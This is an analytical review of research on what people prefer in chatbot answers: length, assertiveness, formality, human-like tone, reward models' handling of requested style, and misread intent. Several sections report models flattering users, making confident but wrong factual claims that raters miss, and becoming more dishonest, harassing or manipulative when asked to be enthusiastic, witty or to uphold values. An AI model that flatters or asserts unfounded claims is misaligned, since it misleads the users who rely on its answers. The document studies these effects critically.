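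Groups can still rank models differently. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. A slight tendency shared by a group has little effect on one person's vote, but it can separate two closely matched models when thousands of votes are added up.

### Why length helps on the Arena and not in HUMAINE

Chen and colleagues estimated a length coefficient for the Arena that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.27, while the odds ratio for verbosity in HUMAINE is 0.96. The two studies differ in how they measure length, what people compare, who votes and which models took part.

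The most likely reason is a difference in measurement. The Arena counts tokens, whereas HUMAINE uses a language model's rating of how verbose a response is. Prolific says that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. This doesn't show a strong preference for brevity, because if the loser had been wordier in most of the other pairs, the odds ratio would be far below 0.96. In roughly two-thirds of the pairs, then, the scores must have shown no difference in verbosity, or none large enough for Prolific to count. Token counts are almost never equal, so the scores probably miss many differences that the Arena's regression includes.

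The scores may also be closer to a measure of padding than of length. Answers that contain more need more words, so a measure of length would normally correlate with substance, but the scores' correlation with substance is −0.02. Prolific itself says that an answer that is long because it is complete wins through its completeness. If the scores do measure padding, HUMAINE's estimate mainly reflects the direct effect of wordiness, whereas the Arena's coefficient also includes credit for the information in longer answers. People could then dislike padding slightly and still vote for longer answers on the Arena.

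Participants' comments fit this explanation. Some complained of "a thesis every time" but chose the model anyway because its content was richer. A comparison with Liu's analysis of Arena votes also fits. In that analysis, matching the models on strength sharply reduced the word-count coefficient, while in HUMAINE, holding model strength fixed barely changes the odds ratio for verbosity, which is expected if the scores don't simply track the number of words.

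Conversation length may also matter. Over six turns, a user can ask a concise model for whatever it left out, but has to read a wordy model's padding every time. Scale AI's users were also in the middle of conversations and preferred longer answers, but they compared only the next answer, not whole conversations.

The difference is harder to explain by who votes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also recruited their raters through Prolific. Those raters gave higher scores to longer answers, up to the length at which repetition became a problem, even though they were paid a fixed amount per pair and so had a reason to want less to read. The study differed from HUMAINE in the other respects: it counted words, showed single answers to prompts that the raters hadn't written, and used models from 2023.

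The remaining possible explanation is the age of the models. Newer models may already write as much as people want or more, in which case extra words would no longer help. The peak in Hosking and colleagues' data shows that extra words do stop helping at some point. But Chen and colleagues' data are only about a year older than HUMAINE's latest, and clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* still preferred longer answers when the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. That study doesn't hold model strength fixed, so it can't show how much length itself affected their preferences.

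Prolific could test the first explanation by counting the tokens in its transcripts and fitting the same regression. Its current result shows that people don't prefer answers that a language model rates as wordy, which is narrower than showing that longer answers don't win.

### When people can't judge the answer

All these studies treat people's choices as the standard. This is reasonable for length or tone, since readers know best whether an answer was tiresome to read, but much less so for accuracy. When Petrova and colleagues asked people which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of their judgments were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or people may have had no way to tell which was better.

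In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 736 clinicians compared answers to clinical questions and rated each answer from −2 to 2 for harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or below counted as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead or harm. Longer answers failed on accuracy 50% of the time, compared with 24% for shorter ones, and the figures for harmlessness were almost the same. Length may not have caused the failures, because difficult cases probably call for longer answers. Accuracy failures were also more common when the case description was long, at 39% against 24%.

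In about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, the clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated worse. They chose the one they had rated less accurate 2% of the time, and the one they had rated more harmful 4% of the time. Equal ratings were more common. The chosen answer was rated no more accurate than the other in 39% of comparisons and no safer in 46%. Two good answers can deserve the same rating, so many of these choices may have been sensible. The long answers' high failure rate therefore doesn't mean that clinicians usually picked the more dangerous of two answers.

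The paper also concludes that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does (52% against 48% of the explained variation). But it counts length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as surface features, and an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Each group alone gives a measure of fit between 0.55 and 0.59, and together they reach only 0.73, so these results can't show how much of the preference was for presentation.

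The ranking of models gives a clearer reason for caution, because the model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, and the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7%. Across the 12 models in the published table, preference and this failure rate are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). The paper's chart gives a correlation of −0.61, which the table's figures don't reproduce. The models answered different sets of cases, so neither their failure rates nor their preference scores can serve as a fair safety ranking.

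Hosking and colleagues had shown one way style can hide errors. In their first experiment, one group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group marked errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. The crowd workers didn't see these instructions. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

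| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowd workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. In the assertive answers, the crowd workers reported errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did. The percentages suggest that the researchers checked only 50 to 60 answers for each instruction, so the rise in the errors they found could be chance. They also knew what the experiment was testing and acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is far too large to be chance. The crowd workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but that takes time, and a confident tone may have made it seem unnecessary.

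Answers rated more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone raised the scores. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality, because the models differed in other ways too.

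HUMAINE's newer data show an effect in the same direction. At equal model strength, better-calibrated responses, whose confidence more closely matched the evidence, lost slightly more often than they won (odds ratio 0.91). A language model did the scoring here too, and people may have been reacting to an unhelpful lack of commitment.

### Ranking models by "taste"

Prolific proposes a second ranking, the taste board, which it describes as experimental. The ranking estimates each model's strength after removing what the regression associates with sycophancy, length and ungrounded confidence. Prolific intends it to measure quality rather than popularity.

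The taste ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary ranking, so a typical model among the 51 moves about two places. The top four models are the same in both. Claude Opus 4.7 rises from ninth to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth to tenth, so surface appeal may have helped some popular models.

This close agreement can't show that the ordinary ranking measures quality. Both rankings come from the same votes, and removing three features with small effects was unlikely to change the order much. If the scoring model measures flattery inaccurately, the correction also removes too little of it. Humour, warmth and other features that the correction leaves out still count in a model's favour, as does any false claim that participants didn't notice.

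The ranking also can't show whether all 51 models became more flattering by the same amount, because their order would stay the same. Prolific looked for such a trend separately and found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between a model's sycophancy and when it joined the comparison. But the share of votes that it classes as decided by surface features rose from 6.6% to nearly 9% between mid-2025 and 2026. Prolific attributes the rise to models becoming more alike in substance, so a small preference for flattery decides more votes.

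## Formality and human-like tone

Formality is harder for a program to measure than the number of words or headings, because no single feature determines it. A writer can sound more formal by turning a verb into a noun, dropping "I" or choosing a longer word. The PROFILE study used GPT-4o to judge whether a summary was as formal as the original post. Corpus linguists have an older method for describing such differences, and researchers have recently applied it to language models.

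### Where model prose departs from human prose

Linguists call the variety of language suited to a situation a register. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a study of which of 67 grammatical and lexical features of English tend to occur together. He found six dimensions along which texts vary. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, both count towards a dimension he interpreted as narrative, because stories have many of both and legal contracts have few of either.

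In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used the dimensions to compare 16 models with human writers. They took texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and had each model continue from the first 500 words. They also told the models trained as assistants to keep the same manner and style, because these models tended to treat the text as a problem to solve. The researchers then placed the model's continuation and the author's own on each dimension.

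| Dimension | Contrast | Typical shift in the models' text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, interactive text against informational text | Towards informational |
| 2 | Narrative against non-narrative | Small |
| 3 | References that depend on the situation against explicit ones | Towards explicit, often strongly |
| 4 | Open persuasion against neutral exposition | No common direction reported |
| 5 | Abstract against non-abstract information | Towards non-abstract |
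| 6 | Information elaborated on the spot against integrated information | Small |

Human authors also drift within a text. On Dimension 1, the second parts of the human texts scored 1.5 lower on average than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore divide each model's average deviation by a measure of this human variation:

score on a dimension = average of (human second part − model continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

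A model's overall score is the square root of the sum of its six squared scores. Dividing by the standard error stops a dimension on which human texts vary widely from dominating the total. However, the standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, it is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a score of 20 on one dimension would mean that the average shift was only one standard deviation of the differences between the two parts of human texts. The scores can rank models on the same corpus, but they don't measure how noticeable a shift would be to a reader.

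The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been trained further to act as an assistant, matched human style most closely. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. Another base model, OpenAI's old davinci-002, did very well on Dimension 3, where most of the others failed. Some texts by the assistant version of Llama had almost identical scores on Dimensions 1 and 4, however different the originals were. The chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from the text-completion version mainly in fiction, while their journalism and academic prose were much the same.

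Style depends on the prompt as well as on training. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that OpenAI had used in ChatGPT, its style became closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a short prompt. The randomness setting had no systematic effect. The models also deviated more in Czech than in English. The best overall score in Czech was close to 40, only slightly below the worst scores in English. But the Czech score combines eight dimensions instead of six and comes from a different corpus, so part of the difference may come from how the scores were calculated.

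*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reached similar conclusions from individual features. Six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, continued 500-word passages written by people. The assistant models used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often, according to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). A classifier using 66 features correctly identified whether a human or a particular one of the six models had written a text 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Reinhart notes in *llm style* that the denser, more academic style appeared even when the prompt was fiction or a television script.

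The nominalisation counts support the shift on Dimension 3 that Milička and colleagues report in the benchmark, because nominalisations are among Biber's markers of explicit reference. Without the counts, the direction of that shift would be in some doubt, since their table lists the two ends of the dimension in the reverse of Biber's order. Reinhart and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used passives without a named agent about half as often as people. Such passives are a marker of Biber's abstract style, which fits the shift on Dimension 5. Model prose has more of the nouns that people associate with official writing but fewer of the passives, so it is not simply more formal than human prose.

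Models also change the register of text people have already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays people wrote themselves with essays written using a language model. The model-assisted essays had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the models were supposed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas human revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The paper concludes that models fail to infer and preserve what users want in their writing. The word counts show that the models changed the essays' voice, but they don't measure whether readers liked the result less.

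### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, did compare tone with preferences. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to estimate whether a text sounds more like something a person said or something that came from a non-human source. For a text s,

HumT(s) = log [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ]

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the phrase followed by the text. "Hello!" scores above zero because people say hello far more often than things do, and a piece of computer code scores below zero. If GPT-2 found all three versions equally probable, the formula as printed would give log 2, or 0.69, so zero isn't a neutral point. This doesn't matter when the aim is to compare two responses. HumT uses only the first 300 characters, so an opening such as "Happy to help!" can weigh heavily.

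The measure agreed reasonably well with human judgment. Four students familiar with the project labelled samples of model responses and web pages as human-like or not. They agreed substantially with one another, and the texts they called human-like scored higher on average.

The name HumT can still mislead, because the score measures how personal and conversational a text sounds, and people often write impersonally. Answers written by people scored higher than models' answers to the same prompts, but ordinary web text scored lower than the models' answers, although people wrote much of it. High-scoring responses contain more verbs, more signs of warmth and more pronouns, especially "I". Low-scoring responses have longer words, longer sentences and more analytical language. This contrast is close to the one in Biber's Dimension 1.

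Cheng and colleagues then compared the average scores of preferred and rejected responses in five datasets.

| Dataset | Who supplied the preferences | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit voters | Comments written by people |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers hired for Anthropic's research | Model responses |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Model responses |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena Conversations | Visitors from about 14,000 IP addresses | Model responses |
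| PRISM | About 1,500 participants in 75 countries | Model responses |

In all five datasets, the preferred responses had lower average scores for human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that users prefer less human-like output, but only HH-RLHF, the Arena data and PRISM record people choosing between models' responses. The UltraFeedback result reflects the preferences of an automatic judge.

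The differences are also small. PRISM has the largest, with averages of 0.04 for preferred responses and 0.08 for rejected ones. The paper prints these figures the other way round, which must be a slip because it later describes the preferred responses as less human-like. Since HumT is a logarithm, the gap corresponds to a ratio of about 1.04, which the paper describes as 4% less human-like. With hundreds of thousands of examples, even a slight difference is statistically significant. Greetings were the exception in PRISM, with preferred responses 3% more human-like, though not significantly so. Race, gender, age and familiarity with language models made no significant difference to people's preferences.

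It is less clear that tone caused the choices, because Cheng and colleagues compare averages without holding length or model strength fixed. Longer texts tend to have lower HumT scores, so a preference for longer answers would produce the same pattern. The responses in their examples also differ in substance, so readers may have rejected them for reasons other than tone. When a user asked how to make some code asynchronous, the rejected response cheerfully offered to help, while the preferred one explained how to do it. In another pair, a weak model claimed to be 30 years old.

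Model strength might also explain an apparent conflict with the Arena's own analysis. Chen and colleagues found that friendly, enthusiastic answers did slightly better than neutral ones in a regression that controlled for each model's strength. Cheng and colleagues found that warmer responses lost more often in Arena votes from 2023, when some weak models were chatty. But friendliness and human-like tone aren't the same thing, so both findings could be right.

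If Cheng and colleagues are right about the direction of the preference, making models write more like people could make users less satisfied. On the same prompts, people's answers score higher on HumT than models' answers, but the responses users prefer score lower than the ones they reject. Training a chatbot to match human answers would therefore raise its HumT scores and move its tone further from what users prefer. Closer imitation could still be right in other settings. The preference datasets consist mostly of questions and requests to an assistant, whereas someone who asks for the next page of a memoir presumably wants the memoir's register.

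### Training a model to sound less human

To test whether they could reduce human-like tone, Cheng and colleagues selected 500 preference pairs in which the preferred response had the lower HumT score. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation and called the result DumT. They also trained a control model on 500 pairs chosen without regard to tone.

DumT's responses to 3,565 new prompts had lower HumT scores than those of both the original and the control. The control also scored lower than the original, which suggests that ordinary preference data already pushes models slightly toward lower scores.

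It was less clear which model people preferred. Three people chose between the two models' responses to each of 500 prompts on which DumT sounded noticeably less human than the original model. The majority preferred DumT for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a lead of only about one standard error. DumT's lead was nine percentage points on prompts from PRISM, five on prompts from the Arena and one on prompts from UltraFeedback.

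People who chose DumT often said that it was less wordy, so part of its appeal may have been brevity. Others objected to a machine claiming to be sorry. Those who chose the original liked its friendliness. Cheng and colleagues don't report a human comparison between DumT and the control model, which would show whether selecting pairs by tone achieved anything beyond ordinary preference training.

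They also say that DumT preserved performance, citing RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. DumT improved on the original model in reasoning, safety and difficult chat, but did worse in ordinary chat, where the benchmark sometimes treats the response with pleasantries as the better one. In one set of mathematics problems, "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that has learned to avoid "I" could do well there without checking the mathematics. RewardBench also tests only how a model scores responses, so it doesn't show that DumT's own answers remained as accurate as before.

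### Experiments that vary formality

Tone and formality overlap but aren't the same, since a letter from a bank can be personal without being casual. Some experiments have varied register directly. For *Chatbots language design* (2021), researchers collected conversations between tourists and human assistants in different situations, then used them to write pairs of replies that gave equivalent information in different wording and style. Participants, who believed a chatbot had written all the replies, rated them for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. Several linguistic features were associated with the ratings, so register influenced people's opinions even when the information stayed the same. The replies differed in many features at once, so the study doesn't show which level of formality people prefer.

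Tone may matter less when people use a chatbot than when they judge isolated replies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments on tone, reports that people who used a live chatbot rated its casual style as warmer than its formal style, but found no other differences between the two. Similarly, people who read a dialogue found the chatbot more caring after it expressed sympathy, but these expressions had no overall effect on people who talked to it themselves.

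In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) asked office workers how formal a chatbot should be in different applications.

| Application | Average preferred formality |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 2.89 |
| Coding | 2.79 |
| All applications | 2.58 |
| Wellbeing | 2.39 |
| Gaming | 2.10 |

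One participant expected the professionalism of an accountant, lawyer or doctor. Another warned that answers become wordy and less clear if they are too formal, but seem unreliable if they are not formal enough. *Why Bother Me Again?* summarises the study as finding that people who could adjust a live chatbot chose, on average, a level of formality between informal and moderately formal.

These results suggest that people want a middle level of formality that depends on the task, which would explain why a single coefficient for formality could be close to zero or change sign between datasets. People do prefer informal responses in some preference datasets and more formal ones in others. The results don't show how far current models are from the level people want, because none of these experiments asked people to choose between two ordinary model answers that differed only in formality.

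### Why formality is hard to isolate

Asking a model for a more formal answer usually changes other things about the answer too. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, measured which stylistic traits go together while choosing traits for a benchmark. A language model scored 10,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, on 97 traits such as "verbose" and "anxious". The researchers dropped traits with little variation and used principal component analysis to group the rest.

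One of the resulting components correlates positively with "dry" (0.80), "neutral" (0.79) and "formal" (0.75), and negatively with "enthusiastic" (−0.86) and "colloquial" (−0.75). These correlations are called loadings. Squaring the loading for "formal" shows that the component accounts for about 56% of the variation in formality. The loadings also imply a correlation of about −0.64 between formality and enthusiasm, before any contribution from the other components. If people preferred the more formal of two texts, they might have been reacting against the enthusiasm of the other.

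These figures describe users' prompts. In the corresponding analysis of 10,000 model responses, emotional neutrality and casualness are the leading traits of separate components. "Casual" goes with "colloquial", "conversational" and "playful", while "emotionally neutral" goes with "dry" and "clinical". Responses that are casual but emotionally neutral should therefore be easier to find than ones that are casual but not conversational. Since a single language model scored every trait, some of the overlap between traits may reflect how that model applies the words.

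*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) used a casual and a formal version of a chatbot. Both scripts were written by hand because generated replies would not have given enough control. The two versions asked the same three questions, and only the text leading up to each question varied in style.

Spohn and colleagues built APM to test whether a model can learn a user's unstated style preferences from earlier conversations. They doubted that an automatic judge could measure this directly. When they told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, the judge's personalisation score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10.

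APM therefore assigns preferences at random. In one run, simulated users who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers, and in another they might want the opposite. A judge scores each answer separately on ten traits, including "casual", and the benchmark adds up the scores, giving positive weights to traits the user likes and negative weights to those the user dislikes. Because the weights average zero across runs, a model that ignores the user can't gain on average by writing in a style that the judge happens to favour.

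The best method used a small classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from two earlier conversations, then gave Qwen a matching instruction. Qwen's personalised answers beat the unpersonalised ones in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This rose to 74% when the correct preference was supplied, so predicting the preference was a large part of the difficulty, but even a correct instruction often failed to produce a better-scoring answer. The benchmark doesn't report results for casualness separately. Because its users are artificial, it measures how well a system can learn arbitrary tastes, not which tastes real people have.

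### Whether reward models follow a requested style

A model trained to please an average reader will learn to adjust its formality only if the reward model scores formal answers higher when the user needs formality and casual answers higher when the user needs a casual tone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 configurations of reward models and automatic judges on this kind of adjustment. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers with different combinations of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on a five-level scale. A prompt was then written to suit each answer, and each prompt was paraphrased twice.

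One task uses two requests for an explanation of armed robbery. The reward model has to score a terse, highly formal answer highest when the request is for a definition to use in legal documents, and a long, casual answer highest when the request is to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

| Method | Correct in pairs | Best of four correct | Same ranking for all three paraphrases |
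|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | Under 1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored by how preference training changed its probabilities | 55.4% | 31.1% | 58.8% |

The best methods adapt to the request to some extent, but still choose the wrong answer from four options about half the time. The largest model in the table is no more accurate than the much smaller trained reward model, and its rankings change far more often when someone rephrases the request.

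RMGAP gives no separate result for formality, and one can't be calculated directly from its pairs because they all differ on more than one style scale. Zhou and Li required any two style combinations for a task to differ by at least 8 levels in total, and a single scale can contribute at most 4. The two answers about armed robbery differ by 17 levels out of a possible 20. A reward model could choose correctly between them by favouring a short answer for a legal definition, even if formality had no effect on its scores.

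A regression on the published data that included the differences on all five scales could still estimate the contribution of formality without much interference from length. Across the benchmark, average length varies only from about 760 to 835 tokens between levels of formality, compared with 528 to 1,117 between levels of conciseness. The regression would show whether reward models give higher scores to the style that a prompt calls for, as judged by the language models that wrote the prompts. Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the data by hand, but they didn't ask users which of the four answers they wanted.

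## How models interpret requests about style and intent

Reward models often miss the style that a prompt calls for, as RMGAP showed. The model that writes the answer can also misinterpret a request about style. A word such as "enthusiastic" may change its text in ways the user didn't expect. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) defines a phrase's operational semantics as the way the phrase changes a model's output. It introduces the Thesaurus Error Detector (TED), a method for finding phrases whose effects would surprise people.

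### Building a thesaurus from a model's behaviour

TED first represents the effect of each phrase as a list of numbers. The researchers take a plain prompt, such as "write an article about cats", and have the model write an article from the same prompt with "enthusiastic" added. They then calculate how the model's internal representation of the plain prompt would have to change to make that enthusiastic article more likely:

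e(w) = average over prompts of ∇ log P(text written with phrase w | plain prompt)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. Jones and colleagues calculate it for the numbers that represent the first token of the user's prompt. Averaging the gradient over 100 prompts removes most of what is specific to cats.

Two phrases have similar effects if their gradients point in nearly the same direction. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. For Llama 3 8B, a pair counts as similar at 0.98 or more and as dissimilar below −0.5. For Mistral 7B, the limits are 0.93 and −0.1. The result is a thesaurus that groups words by their effect on the model's text.

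The second thesaurus records what people expect. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether asking for one quality should also give a text more of another. Three people judged each pair of qualities, and an expectation counted only if all three agreed. To save money, the researchers had them judge only the 1,260 of 27,084 pairs that the model's thesaurus listed as similar or dissimilar. The researchers also made a cheaper version in which a language model replaced the annotators.

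TED flags two kinds of mismatch:

- An unexpected side effect is a pair that the model's thesaurus lists as similar although people expect no such link, such as "light-hearted" and "insulting".
- An inadequate update is a pair that people expect to go together but the model's thesaurus lists as dissimilar, as when a request for a thorough text doesn't make it more detailed.

The gradients are only approximate, so the researchers tested the flagged pairs on real output. The model responded to 100 prompts with and without the phrase, and GPT-4 judged which response had more of the other quality. The success rate is the share of prompts on which the predicted change occurred. As a baseline, they tested pairs chosen from people's expectations without the model's thesaurus.

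They did this for two tasks. In one, the model wrote blog posts, essays and similar pieces, and in the other, it edited its own answers to ethical questions. The editing task copies a step in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its answers according to written principles and then training it on the revisions. The table gives average success rates with the human thesaurus.

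| Model and task | Side effects, TED | Side effects, baseline | Inadequate updates, TED | Inadequate updates, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, writing | 79.7% | 48.1% | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, editing | 85.6% | 43.2% | 61.5% | 14.1% |
| Mistral 7B, writing | 66.5% | 36.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |
| Mistral 7B, editing | 71.0% | 44.0% | 30.4% | 10.9% |

TED is clearly better than the baseline at finding side effects. A judge picking between the two texts at random would score 50%, so the baseline rates of 37% to 48% don't show that side effects are common. The results for inadequate updates are less certain. Their margins of error suggest they come from about 11 pairs for Mistral and only two or three for Llama, compared with 30 for each side-effect figure.

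### What the mismatches mean

GPT-4 rated Llama 3's "enthusiastic" pieces as more dishonest than the plain versions 97% of the time. When Mistral edited its answers to be "witty", the answers became more harassing 78% of the time. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope credited the telescope with finding water vapour in the Martian atmosphere, which "could be a sign of past or present life", but astronomers had already known about the vapour for decades.

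The judge compared two texts, so the enthusiastic one only had to seem slightly worse each time. The 97% therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the enthusiastic articles were dishonest. Some of the published examples are mild. To show that "playful" makes text more unpleasant, the paper quotes an article on wildlife photography that says animals don't need "your paparazzi vibes". GPT-4's judgments seem to match people's, since it agreed with the annotators 97% of the time when all three of them gave the same verdict.

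A larger gap is that Jones and colleagues didn't ask human writers to do the same tasks. A person told to write an enthusiastic article about a telescope might exaggerate too, even if they would say in the abstract that enthusiasm doesn't imply dishonesty. The study therefore shows that these models' output differs from what people expect a word like "enthusiastic" to imply, but it doesn't show that people given the same tasks would write differently.

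The side effects still matter to anyone choosing the wording of instructions. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters slightly favour enthusiastic answers, so a developer might add "enthusiastic" to a model's standing instructions and get more exaggeration as well. Jones and colleagues suggest trying "energetic" instead. The problem could also affect training. Jones and colleagues took 27 of their phrases for the editing task from the principles Anthropic published for Claude. When Mistral edited answers to support the "value of freedom", the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time. The researchers didn't test Claude, and the two models they tested are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Calculating the gradients requires access to a model's internals, but anyone could repeat the final comparison on a closed model.

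In *ExpressivityBench*, Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can recognise the quality a model was asked to convey. They told seven models to write, for example, a text message that conveys "formal" without using the word. GPT-4o then guessed the quality from a list. The models conveyed emotions well, but they conveyed a writer's identity and social background less clearly than human-written texts did.

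Register is hard to recognise even in human writing. When students read real text messages that earlier annotators had labelled formal or casual, their guesses conveyed 26% of the possible information about the label, equivalent to guessing correctly about 79% of the time. A model can therefore follow a request for formality and still write a message that some readers think is casual.

### One question with two right lengths

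The prompts in both studies name the quality that the text should have, but many prompts name none, so the model has to infer what would suit the user. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) lists "What causes tailbone pain?" among real prompts that need more context for an ideal response. Someone who slipped on the stairs yesterday may want two sentences on the likely cause and when to see a doctor, while a physiotherapy student may want every cause and the signs that distinguish them.

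Suppose 100 people ask the same question, 60 want a long answer and 40 want a short one, and each prefers the answer of the length they wanted. The preference pairs then record 60 wins for the long answer and 40 for the short one, an odds ratio of 1.5. This looks like a mild general preference for length, although each person clearly prefers one length. A model trained on these pairs would write the long answer every time, which is longer than 40 of the people wanted.

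| Strategy | Right length in the first response | Right length in the end | Average number of model turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the long answer | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Ask which they want | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Write the short answer and offer more | 40 | 100 | 1.6 |

Giving a short answer with an offer to expand takes fewer turns than asking a question first, because only the 60 people who want more have to reply. A long answer can't be corrected this way, since the reader has already had to get through it. The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in how much they want to know. If they needed different information, the short answer could be wrong for some of them, and the question would be more useful. A model that has stored a user's preference for brevity could skip the question, though the same student might want two sentences after a fall.

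### How often models misread what users wanted

Intent ranked first among the factors behind people's choices in the PROFILE study, and misread intent was the most frequent complaint in a survey of ChatGPT users. The survey, *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), asked people recruited through Prolific to find conversations from the past 30 days that had disappointed them. After filtering, the data covered 94 users and 377 unsatisfactory responses, all from GPT-3.5. For each response, users rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10 and chose one or more of seven reasons drawn from 59 earlier papers.

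| Reason | Times chosen | Average dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reflect the user's intent, instruction or context | 168 | 5.56 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 107 | 5.09 |
| Format, length, tone or attitude | 106 | 6.14 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 83 | 6.52 |
| Reasoning hard to understand | 27 | 4.81 |
| Refused to answer | 27 | 6.37 |
| Unethical, harmful or biased | 4 | 6.25 |

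Users chose the first reason for about 45% of the responses, but it covers more than unstated intent. It would also include responses that ignored an explicit instruction, and the researchers classify a disappointing tone under both intent and format. The survey collected only bad experiences, so it can't show how often ChatGPT misread people overall.

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with a small sample, does give such a rate. Over two weeks, students submitted their ChatGPT conversations with a note on what they wanted and how it went. Two researchers read the notes and then the transcripts of 194 conversations from 25 students. They counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one, and found 45, about 23% of the total. In 15 conversations, a third of the failures and about 8% of the total, the main fault was that the model answered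 a different question from the one intended. For example, one student pasted in a quotation for grammatical analysis and was annoyed that the model didn't recognise it as a quotation.

The students chose which conversations to submit, so 8% isn't the rate for all their use of ChatGPT. One student sent 16 follow-up prompts and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and only the student's note showed that about a tenth of the content was wrong. Conversations with follow-up prompts failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges, so a long conversation may be a sign of difficulty rather than interest.

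By contrast, *ShareChat* (2025) used a language model to extract users' intentions from the conversations themselves and judge whether the assistant had met them. It found that Claude fully met 88% of intentions, ChatGPT 83%, Gemini 77% and Perplexity 67%. This method can't count intentions that users never put into words, so it probably misses many of the cases found through the students' notes.

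The share of complaints about intent depends on the product and on the reasons each study lists. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), misunderstood intent accounts for 13% of the failures that voice assistant users described, and overly verbose responses account for 17%. In text conversations, *WildFeedback* (2024) attributes 7% of dissatisfaction to style and 5.5% to insufficient detail, and finds that factual problems are a frequent cause.

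Shaikh and colleagues looked for signs of misunderstanding in what users did after the assistant replied. They used conversations from WildChat, whose users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI models. They compared these with conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn, and its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

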